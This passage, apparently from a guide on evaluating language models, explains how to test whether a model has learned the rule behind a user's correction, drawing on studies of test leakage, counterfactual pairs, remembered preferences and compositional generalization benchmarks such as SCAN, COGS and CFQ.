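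The most distant test cases for a date correction need to differ from those for a programming correction. A random programming problem is a fair test of whether the model has become better at programming in general, but a date correction has no comparable general skill to test. Once the intended rule no longer applies, the only cases left are look-alikes and unrelated text, in which the model should change nothing.

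### Excluding stored answers

Held-out cases are harder to keep separate from what the model has seen when there are several corrections. Roy Choudhury and colleagues, for example, built a system called FD-SCoPE to answer questions about cancer trials. Its 1,500 questions belong to 31 families, such as which platinum drug a trial used or how often patients received a dose. The researchers randomly drew about a fifth of each family, 299 questions in total, and supplied the reference answers as simulated expert corrections. The system turned these into 24 short programs. Where it had at least six different values to learn from, it set 30% of them aside and accepted a program only if the program agreed with at least 90% of the values used to learn it and at least 90% of those set aside.

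F1 rose by 7 points on the other 1,201 questions, which were new but concerned the same trial records. A held-out question could ask which platinum drug a trial used when a correction had already named it. A system that had only stored that the trial used carboplatin would answer correctly without having learned a rule.

For this reason, the researchers also ran the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values rose by 6.4 points, to 90.5%. Corrections from all the trials raised it to 91.9% on the same values, so seeing answers about these trials added only 1.4 points.

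Some stored answers could still have helped, because the researchers divided the trials but not the text recorded in them, and the same drug name could occur in both halves. A program that stored the entry "nivolumab: PD-1" (a drug and the protein it targets) from the first half would also work on that drug in the second. The system even accepts such lists for families where it can't test a program on new values. For drug targets, a list may be all a user wants, since no general rule leads from a drug's name to its target. For a rule about dosing schedules, a stricter test would keep each distinct schedule text in one half only.

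The gains were also uneven. Ten families improved by more than a percentage point, including dosing schedules, which rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, while 20 hardly changed. The remaining family, on anti-VEGF drugs (which block the growth of blood vessels), is the one whose score collapsed when the system reused a neighboring family's program. The researchers had drawn corrections from every family, so the system had presumably received some about these drugs and still applied the wrong rule. This failure lowered the overall average by only about 1.3 points.

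Real corrections may produce smaller gains. The simulated ones were always consistent with the reference answers, and no clinician used the system in the study.

### Four ways for held-out cases to leak

A held-out case leaks when it shares something with the corrected examples that lets a model succeed without the rule. The near steps in a ladder share features with those examples on purpose, so the danger is a case that the tester counts as distant when it is close.

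Fifty rewordings of the meeting sentence all belong at step 2, and a tester who assigns them to different steps of the ladder will overestimate how far the correction reaches. Test cases can also repeat training cases under different labels. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), no problem number occurs in both training and test data, yet 31.4% of the 950 test rows repeat a training problem word for word. Removing those rows lowered the score only slightly, from 0.961 to 0.955. Recomputing the score without the repeated cases is a good check whenever some overlap is unavoidable.

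Exact matching misses most rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items equivalent to test questions. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they found. They then trained the model on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its score on the other half, which it had not seen in any version, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Its score on a related benchmark stayed flat, but it was close to guessing there, so this is only weak evidence that the gain was narrow.

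Searching by similarity and having a language model judge the closest pairs is practical for large test sets, but a person can read a few hundred date sentences. It also helps to take some in-scope cases from an independent source, such as real newsletters, in case the model has adapted to the style of the tester's sentences.

A lower score on reworded cases doesn't prove memorization. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered the original correctly and failed on a paraphrase, but in many other cases the reverse happened. The tester should count changes in both directions.

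A held-out case can be new as a whole but still share names, dates or events with the corrections. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) reports this kind of overlap in a dataset where each item has two sentences and a condition for comparing them. Only 0.04% of complete test items also appeared in training, but 27% of the individual test sentences and 41% of the conditions did. The tester should therefore list the dates, names and events in the corrections and search for each of them in the held-out cases. If the user has corrected 03/04/2026 and 07/08/2026, neither date should appear beyond step 0, because a model could have memorized the replacement for that date.

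**Shared templates.** "The concert is on 09/10/2026" uses the same template as the corrected sentence, with a new event and date. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) showed how much sharing a template can inflate a score. They built a simple system for turning English questions into database queries, which could only pick a query it had seen in training and fill in new names. When the data was split by question, as is usual, the system scored 80% on questions about university courses and 95% on questions about restaurants. When no query pattern appeared in both the training and test data, it scored 0% on both.

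To check for this, the tester replaces specific words with their types, so that the concert sentence becomes "The EVENT is on DATE". Sentences that become identical form a group, which must stay together at one step. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) describes a split that masks the names of database tables and columns as well as values, because masking only the values could leave queries with the same structure on both sides. Testing new combinations of familiar parts requires a further kind of split.

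A test can include familiar templates alongside new ones. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a competition on questions about health records that included both seen and unseen templates. In a date test, scoring the two separately would show whether the model depends on the sentence pattern.

If the assistant being tested writes its own held-out cases, such as a hundred sentences with dates, the test may favor it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first on its own test. The bias was smaller for all three when the models still wrote the texts but an independent program graded the translations. Part of the bias seems to arise because each model writes in its own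 repetitive patterns, which it then translates more easily.

The researchers worked mainly with languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which models have little training text, and they expect less bias in widely used languages. English sentences about invoices may therefore be fairly safe, but the problem is easy to avoid by having a person or a different model write the cases, as GPT-5.2 did for the coding ladder. If several models write them, the tester can compare each text with others by the same model and with texts by the other models. Xu and colleagues found that texts by one model resembled each other more, even when their topics differed, and that choosing a more varied subset reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

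## Changing one detail to see whether the answer follows the rule

In-scope cases and look-alikes usually differ in several ways, so a difference in the model's answers can have more than one cause. In a counterfactual perturbation, the tester changes one feature of a test case, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the answer changes as the rule requires.

There are two kinds of change. A surface change alters a detail the rule ignores, such as the day of the meeting, so the model should still write the month in words. A condition change alters a detail the rule depends on. For example, if the date moves from a sentence to a data field, the model should leave the digits alone. In the table below, each row changes one detail of the row above it.

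| Input | Change | Repeats the fix | Learns the rule | Over-applies the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting is on 03/04/2026" | none | words | words | words |
| "The meeting is on 11/05/2026" | surface | digits | words | words |
| `meeting_date: 11/05/2026` | condition | digits | digits | words |

A model that only repeats the fix fails the surface change, and it gets the data field right only because it leaves every new date unchanged. A model that over-applies the correction passes the surface change but fails the condition change.

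It makes sense to score the last two rows as a pair that counts as a success only when both answers are right. A model that changes every date gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs. Separate averages can't replace this score. A model that is right in 60% of the sentences and 60% of the data fields could be right on both in anywhere from 20% to 60% of the pairs.

In 2020, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues proposed "contrast sets", groups of slightly altered test items, to examine where a model switches from one answer to another. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites contrast sets as one of the precedents for its test of remembered preferences.

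Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, apply the same distinction to AI agents' memories. A memory of how to drive should still apply in new surroundings, but a memory that "X" is a mathematical symbol should not apply when the conversation turns to social media. They compare the model's internal states rather than its answers, and report that answers alone often failed to reveal a misleading memory. Passing tests with both kinds of change is therefore better evidence of what a model does than of what it has stored.

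### Surface changes to names, numbers and wording

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, into templates. They filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Scores were consistently lower than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Adding one irrelevant clause to a problem lowered scores far more. The score of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

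The conclusion was stronger than the statistics supported. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the model's scores on the 50 sets of variants with its score on the original 100 questions, treating the original score as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the comparison should allow for chance in both datasets. Chance matters with so few original questions, because a model that can solve 80% of such questions will often score 76% or 84% on a particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive testing would add little to the main focus of their paper.

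Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight. They also discovered that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, so a supposedly superficial change had made the arithmetic harder. To separate the two effects, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The sum, γ, rises by one whenever a number gets ten times larger. They then fitted the equation

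log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*·*V* + *c*·γ

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> reflects the difficulty of template *i*, and *V* is 1 for a new variant and 0 for an original. If *b* is negative, variants are harder than originals even when the numbers are equally large. With γ in the equation, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant.

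A non-significant result undermines a general claim about how language models reason, though it doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, especially with only 100 originals. The same equation works for dates if the tester replaces γ with whatever makes some cases harder, such as text length.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy again dropped sharply at first, but many of the added clauses could reasonably affect the answer. In one, three of a basketball player's shots were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant, and on those problems accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Claude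 Opus, as a second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses as irrelevant, and accuracy did not clearly drop on those either.

A set of 117 problems is too small to rule out a modest effect. But the drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published its study, so progress in newer models can't fully explain the change. Some of the original drop may have come from ambiguous questions.

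Other researchers have changed the wording and kept the facts. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used 100 questions in six subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase and once with indirect references, which describe an important person or thing instead of naming it. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B both lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions. GPT-4o lost nothing on those and gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written itself.

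These figures need some caution. The drop for indirect references is 7.0 points when averaged by model but 11.5 when averaged by subject, although both averages should describe the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29%, close to guessing among four options, which looks more like a technical fault than a lack of knowledge. The indirect questions are also harder by design because the model must first work out which person the description refers to, and this alone could lower the score. The six models are also well behind current ones.

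### Condition changes in user feedback

Stephan and colleagues' 2024 test of user feedback used in-scope prompts, near-scope prompts that only resembled them, and out-of-scope prompts unrelated to the feedback. For the user who wants only code in reply to Python coding questions, one near-scope prompt was a question about good C++ libraries for trees, and one out-of-scope prompt was a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

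The C3PO method uses these groups for training as well as testing. GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts for a piece of feedback, and the unrelated prompts come from an existing collection. C3PO then fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that follow the feedback when a prompt is in scope, and to keep its original answers for the other two groups.

Stephan and colleagues tried 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small model. They scored each answer between −1 and 1 by how much better or worse it followed the feedback than the original model's answer did. *S*<sub>in</sub> is the average score on in-scope prompts. *S*<sub>out</sub> is the average size of the change on the other prompts, whether up or down. The overall score is

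*S*<sub>overall</sub> = (*S*<sub>in</sub> + 1 − *S*<sub>out</sub>)/2.

With the feedback in the prompt, *S*<sub>in</sub> was 0.68, *S*<sub>out</sub> was 0.50 and the overall score was 0.59. That is poor, because a model that ignored the feedback everywhere would score 0.5. When the researchers asked the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied, *S*<sub>out</sub> fell to 0.25 and *S*<sub>in</sub> to 0.40, so the overall score hardly changed. C3PO had an *S*<sub>in</sub> of 0.56 and an *S*<sub>out</sub> of 0.15, for an overall score of 0.71.

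The *S*<sub>out</sub> in these results averages near-scope prompts with unrelated ones. A correction test should report them separately, since good behavior on unrelated prompts can hide bad behavior on near-scope ones. The near-scope prompts are also new questions rather than altered versions of the in-scope ones. A request for a queue class in Python differs from a question about C++ libraries in topic, programming language and type of answer, so one can't tell from the comparison which difference the model responded to.

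### The same preference in two situations

Each of PairPref's 1,227 pairs keeps the same stored preference and request but changes the situation. The preference is true in both situations but should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the stored preference is that the user likes extremely spicy food, and the request is "What should I order?" The user is eating alone in one situation and sharing a bowl in the other with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

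The pairs cover 45 preferences and eight types of situation, such as a change in the company or in the time or money available. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them. The model receives the relevant preference in a list of 16 memories, so it doesn't have to retrieve anything. The default instruction is to use relevant memories without forcing them into the answer.

Lu and colleagues ran the test in two formats. In the first, the model chooses from the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges this, one departs from it without comment, and one answers an unrelated request. In the second, the model writes its own reply.

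Let *u*<sup>+</sup> be the model's use of the preference where it fits, and *u*<sup>−</sup> its use where it doesn't. For a chosen reply, each is 1 if the model picks the reply that follows the preference and 0 otherwise. For a written reply, a judge model gives 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how heavily the reply relies on the preference. Selectivity is the difference between the averages:

Δ = E[*u*<sup>+</sup>] − E[*u*<sup>−</sup>].

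Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that followed the preference in 76.4% of the situations where the preference applied and 11.5% of those where it didn't. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, was 64.9 points. A model that always or never follows the preference has a selectivity of zero.

A pair counts as correct only if the model applies the preference in the situation where it fits and not in the other. Written replies must also complete the request in both situations. The table gives selectivity in points and the other measures in percent.

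| Model | Choosing: selectivity | Choosing: pairs right | Writing: selectivity | Writing: preference used in both | Writing: pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 1.5 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 6.8 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9 | 10.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 3.3 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9 | 14.0 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
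| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2 | 10.7 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1 | 8.3 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Seven of the eight models could tell the situations apart when choosing from given replies. When writing their own replies, all eight used the preference in both situations most of the time. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing but the least selective when writing.

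Lu and colleagues ran controls that rule out some simple explanations. When they removed the situation, selectivity in choosing fell to about zero, so the models had been responding to the situation. When they removed the memories, the written replies rarely matched the preference, so the memories had made it appear so often. A cluttered memory list doesn't explain the errors, because with five memories instead of 16, four of the five models tested chose the preference reply more often where it didn't fit. Putting the memories in the user's message or in earlier turns of the conversation made little difference.

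A stricter instruction stating that a preference can be true without being applicable had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5 chose the preference reply less often both in situations where it didn't fit (3.6%) and in those where it did (67.6%), so its selectivity stayed almost the same, at 64.0 points. Grok 4.6's selectivity rose from 17.7 to 30.6 points. In writing, GPT-6 Astra improved from 17.9% to 26.8% of pairs, but two of the five models with results got slightly worse.

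Relevance to the topic isn't enough to determine when a preference applies. A classifier given only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. This is reasonable, because a taste for spicy food is relevant to any question about what to order. A memory system that retrieves a date correction whenever a date appears would have the same problem with data fields.

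To use this design for dates, the tester can keep the request and the date fixed ("Fill in the date of the book club, 11/05/2026") and change only the text around the blank, from "The book club meets on ___" to `book_club_date: ___`.

### Removing the conditions from a stored correction

In PairPref, the model has to work out when a preference applies. *CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests a memory store that records those conditions together with the correction. After an AI agent makes a mistake, the system tries up to four small edits, checks the results with a program, and stores any edit that helps.

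One example is a database query for people aged "at least 18". The agent writes `age > 18`, which leaves out everyone who is exactly 18, and the system corrects this to `age >= 18`. It stores the correction with the condition that the request must include the boundary value. A later request for people "strictly above 18" looks almost the same but excludes the boundary value, so applying the old correction would introduce an error.

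Pu and colleagues used 60 of these look-alike tasks to compare CounterMem with ReasoningBank, the memory method that wrongly removed airlines in the flight-counting test. CounterMem solved 49.8% of the tasks and ReasoningBank 36.4%, a difference of about eight tasks. Harmful use, the share of memory uses that made the outcome worse, was 11.8% for CounterMem and 27.6% for ReasoningBank.

The researchers then removed the conditions from CounterMem's records and left everything else unchanged. Harmful use on look-alike tasks rose from 11.8% to 34.2%. On ordinary tasks it rose only from 4.2% to 6.1%, so a test without look-alikes would have made the conditions seem almost unnecessary.

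The comparison with ReasoningBank probably favors CounterMem, because the researchers built each look-alike task around a condition that CounterMem had already stored. A model wrote a request in which that condition was false, and the researchers kept the task only if a check confirmed this. A user's one-line edit doesn't come with a stored condition, so the software or the model would have to infer it first.

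In another experiment, Pu and colleagues shuffled the stored corrections so that they were matched to the wrong decisions, though each was still valid for the task it came from. Harmful changes per retrieved record rose from 0.03 with correct matching to 0.17 with shuffling, even though the shuffled records changed the agent's actions less often overall. Counting how often a memory changes the output would therefore have been misleading.

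CounterMem's instructions for writing a condition are also useful to a tester. The system must be able to check the condition on a new task, and the condition must be one that could be false for a task that looks similar. For the date correction, "The date is in a sentence for readers" meets both requirements. "The text contains a date" fails the second because it is also true of every data field and file name in the test.

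### When the change alters more than it should

The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic changed the difficulty of the problems as well as their surface details. Difficulty can also change in a test with dates if the sentences are short and the data fields are in long files.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) pair each question with altered versions of itself to test whether models reason better about familiar facts than about invented ones. They think an earlier benchmark couldn't answer this because it used different questions for the two kinds of facts, and those questions might not have been equally hard.

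The researchers began with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its names, dates and numbers. Written rules kept the versions comparable. If an article reported 14 casualties, with nine people injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Dates had to stay in the same order, and new numbers had to be close to the old ones. Fifteen people spent a total of about 200 hours checking and correcting the templates.

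On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The gap was smaller across all questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Pairing the questions rules out the possibility that one set simply contained harder questions, but invented names may still be harder to keep apart than famous ones.

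The researchers also calculated a shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers on the fictitious versions that matched the answer to the original question. A model that ignored the text and recalled the real fact would have a high rate. On reasoning questions the rate was only 1.0% to 3.2%, so familiar facts helped the models in some way other than direct recall.

For a date correction, the equivalent shortcut rate is the share of errors in which the model writes "3 April 2026" when the input has a different date. A rate near zero would show that the model isn't copying the corrected text, but not that it has learned the rule, because a model that leaves every new date in digits also has a rate of zero.

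A changed case also has to remain believable. Tighidet and colleagues limited their new numbers partly to avoid giving historical figures lifespans of 800 years. If a newsletter announces that the library reopens in 1850, a good assistant may question the date instead of formatting it, and the tester would find out little about whether it learned the rule behind the correction.

A test gives away the answer if the request states the exception, as in "Put this date in the database, which accepts only digits". PairPref's situations describe circumstances without telling the assistant whether to follow the preference. Lu and colleagues also gave the four replies to a model without the preference or the situation, and dropped a pair if the model chose the preference reply more than once in three tries.

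That check couldn't detect hints in the situations themselves. When the researchers later removed the memories but kept the situations, five models still had a selectivity of 28 to 37 points when choosing a reply. They had never seen the preference, so they must have judged which reply suited the situation. For most of these models, more than half of the apparent selectivity would therefore exist without any memory. In a date test, the uncorrected baseline reveals such selectivity.

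Whether a clause in the mathematics problems was irrelevant turned out to be debatable, and some of PairPref's labels may be too. Two people checked 200 of its pairs after the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of them. They agreed almost perfectly on when a preference applied, but in 16 of the revised pairs, both thought the original labels for the two situations should be swapped. They confirmed the labels of all 93 unrevised pairs.

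They were less sure about the replies, and both accepted the reply that follows the preference in only 78.5% of the fitting situations. This check used a revised sample, so it doesn't give an error rate for the main test, but it suggests that some of the models' choices counted as wrong were defensible.

For dates, the correct answer often becomes less certain as the two test cases become more alike. Suppose the tester puts the sentence "The book club meets on 11/05/2026" first in a newsletter and then in the `description` field of a data file. Only the location changes, but the sentence in the file is both prose for readers and part of a data field, and the intended rule doesn't specify which matters more. A pair that is slightly less closely matched but has a clear correct answer is more useful.

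### Choosing a reply and writing one

Lu and colleagues tested whether models that choose the right reply also write a similar one. They looked only at pairs of situations where a model had chosen correctly in both. When writing their own replies, the models used the preference in both situations in 71.8% to 92.2% of those pairs.

In one case, a user drinks only hand-poured coffee and has just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 was given replies to choose from, it picked the ordinary drip coffee. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop later. The judge model counted this as a failure because the answer followed the preference instead of choosing from what was available. But someone with that preference might think it good advice.

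That example raises the question of how far to trust the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Nobody compared its verdicts on written replies with human ones. It may too readily count an ordinary recommendation as use of a preference, but this can't explain the whole result. In situations where the preference didn't fit, the judge gave the six models with a no-memory control average scores between 65 and 84 out of 100 for using it, compared with between 7 and 16 without the memories. The models clearly use the preference far more often when they are given it, but it is less certain how often that makes the reply bad.

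The formats also differ in what counts as a success, so the gap between 66.4% and 9.3% for Claude Opus 5 isn't an exact measure of lost ability. Lu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap, neither of which they have tested. The list of replies may help because it shows the model that it can set the preference aside. A model may also treat a remembered preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it.

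For a date correction, a multiple-choice question would be even more of a hint. The options "11 May 2026" and "11/05/2026" would point the model to the date format, which it might not account for when writing a newsletter. The main test should have the model write the newsletter or fill in the data file, since that is what the user will ask it to do. This is easier to score than PairPref because a simple program can recognize a date's format without a judge model.

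Multiple choice is still useful for finding out why a model failed. If the model picks digits for a data field from a list of options but writes words when it fills in the file itself, it can recognize the exception but doesn't apply it. If it also picks the wrong format from the list, it has probably misunderstood where the rule applies.

A model can also avoid the decision in a written answer, for example by writing "11 May 2026 (11/05/2026)". Lu and colleagues excluded replies that offered one option with the preference and one without it. Excluding these and invalid outputs removed 6% to 18% of the pairs, depending on the model. In a date test, it is better to keep such answers and decide in advance how to score them. If the answer goes in a data field, two dates will probably break the program that reads it, so the answer should count as wrong.

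## Lessons from tests of compositional generalization

Users usually make more than one correction. Someone might change "03/04/2026" to "3 April 2026", later change "EUR 40" to "40 euros", and then ask for a payment reminder that contains both a date and an amount. The model now has to apply both corrections in one sentence, though it has only received them separately.

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. A person who learns an invented verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Researchers have tested for years whether neural networks can do the same, mostly with artificial languages, and have had to revise several early conclusions. Both the tests and the revisions can help in designing tests that combine corrections.

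### Three ways to split the same commands

The "dax" example comes from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), which introduced a test called SCAN. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A small set of rules generates all the commands, so each has exactly one right answer.

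Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. They split the commands in several ways.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and the other verbs in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

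The networks did well on the random split, but they could have done so by joining familiar pieces, without mastering the rules, because nearly every phrase in those test commands also occurs somewhere in training.

When the command that the networks saw only on its own was "turn left" instead of "jump", the best score was 90.3%. This is probably because the action LTURN also appeared in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump".

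Repeating "jump" didn't make up for this, since the bare command already accounted for about a tenth of all training steps. Variety helped much more. With 8 different combinations of "jump" in training, a network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. (In the partial exposure test, by contrast, extra examples lowered accuracy.)

In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation to the training data 1,000 times. They then tested the network on eight new sentences with "daxy", such as "he is daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions in the training data. If the same holds when a developer trains a model on corrections, the model will learn less from a thousand copies of the meeting sentence than from a few dozen varied sentences.

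The "jump" split also doesn't show whether the network failed to combine the parts or hadn't learned enough about one of them. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addresses this with splits in which every word appears in combinations in the training data. Training might include "walk right" and "jump around left", while the test requires "jump around right". The networks generalized more often on these splits, but still not consistently.

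### A separate set for new combinations

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences that are closer to ordinary English. The model must turn each one into a logical form, a formula that represents its meaning. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(*x*<sub>1</sub>) AND smile.agent(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>), which means that *x*<sub>1</sub> is a cat and is the one smiling in event *x*<sub>2</sub>.

COGS has an ordinary test set, which resembles the training data, and a generalization set with 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of new combination. For example, "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), but the generalization set uses it as the object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on the ordinary set and 16% to 35% on the generalization set. Generalization scores had a standard deviation of 6 to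 8 points across runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

The hedgehog case is lexical because it puts a known word into a known sentence structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in fixed templates. Structural cases require a new structure, as when phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. The networks scored at or near zero on all structural cases.

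COGS measures whether a model extends a pattern to new cases, but not whether it overextends the pattern. As Kim and Linzen point out, English speakers don't say "Emma donated the museum the book", although the same pattern works with "gave". A model that used the pattern with every verb would lose no points, because the generalization set contains no cases where a pattern seems to apply but doesn't.

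### Familiar parts, unfamiliar combinations

Lake and Baroni chose their splits by intuition. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues used a calculation instead. They call the basic parts of an example atoms and the combinations of parts compounds. If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test question is "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because it combines familiar atoms in a new way.

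Their method has four steps:

1. Generate all the examples from a set of rules and record which rules produced each example. The rules are the atoms.
2. Count how often each atom and each compound occurs, giving less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside the same larger one.
3. Start with empty training and test sets and add examples to them in turn. Each time, choose the example that keeps the atom frequencies similar in the two sets and makes the compound frequencies as different as possible.
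4. Occasionally remove an example, so that an unlucky early choice doesn't determine the whole split.

To compare frequencies, they use the formula

divergence = 1 − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>α</sup> *q*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>1−α</sup>

where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of atom or compound *k* in the training set and *q*<sub>*k*</sub> its share in the test set. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike, and the divergence must not exceed 0.02. For compounds, α is 0.1.

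Suppose a user has four rules for prose: write months in words, "3 p.m." instead of "15:00", "40 euros" instead of "EUR 40", and "5 kilometers" instead of "5 km". The rules are the atoms, and two of them apply to each sentence. The table shows two ways to divide 40 sentences equally between the corrections and the test.

| Pair of rules | Split A: corrected | Split A: tested | Split B: corrected | Split B: tested |
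|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Amount and distance | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Date and amount | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Time and distance | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Each rule occurs ten times in every column, so the atom divergence is 0 in both splits. In split A, no pair occurs on both sides, so the compound divergence is 1. In split B, it is

1 − 2(0.45<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.05<sup>0.9</sup>) − 2(0.05<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.45<sup>0.9</sup>) ≈ 0.15.

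One corrected sentence for each tested pair has removed most of the divergence, which is the purpose of the small α. Raised to the power 0.1, a training share of 5% becomes 0.74 and one of 45% becomes 0.92, so a rare pair counts almost as much as a common one. Keysers and colleagues reasoned that whether training includes a combination at all matters more than how often it does. If the user makes each correction in a separate sentence, no pair occurs in the corrections and the tester doesn't need the formula. The formula is useful for dividing a long history of corrected texts into training and test sets.

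Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ, their set of 239,357 questions, mostly about movies, which a model has to turn into database queries. Three types of network scored 97% to 99% on a random split but averaged 15% to 19% on three splits with maximum compound divergence. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length.

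The three hardest splits had almost the same divergence, but on one of them the networks scored 29% to 37%, about twice the average. The most common error on that split was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best network ignored "female" in a question about a "female Spanish film producer". A model that has to follow two corrections at once could similarly follow one and ignore the other.

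### How later work revised the early conclusions

The low score on COGS was partly the result of stopping training too early. Developers often stop when a model no longer improves on validation examples that resemble the training data. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, noticed that any reasonable model scores nearly 100% on such examples in COGS long before it stops improving on new combinations. When they turned off early stopping in the original code, the score on the generalization set rose from 35% to 65%. Further changes to the training setup raised it to 81%.

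Csordás and colleagues also showed that SCAN's length split tests generalization to unseen combinations as well as to longer outputs. Training is limited to commands that require at most 22 actions, which excludes some combinations entirely, and these make up 80% of the test set. The researchers raised the limit in steps, which returned the missing combinations to training while the test commands still required longer outputs than any in training. Their best model, which represents the positions of words relative to one another, scored 20% with the original limit and 100% once training included commands with up to 26 actions, so length alone did not cause most of its original failures.

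Another revision concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text before it sees the task. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested T5, a pretrained model from Google. The standard version of T5 scored 83% on COGS and 94% on SCAN's "jump" split, where the same network without pretraining scored zero. It scored only 14% on SCAN's length split. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) reports that T5's answers on other length splits were hardly ever longer than the longest ones in training, which helps explain the low score.

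The 83% may overstate how well T5 generalizes. COGS allows only one training sentence with "hedgehog", but T5's pretraining text surely included the word as both subject and object. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which children hear "This is a wug" and complete "There are two ___". If the word were "slug", a child could answer from memory instead of applying the plural rule.

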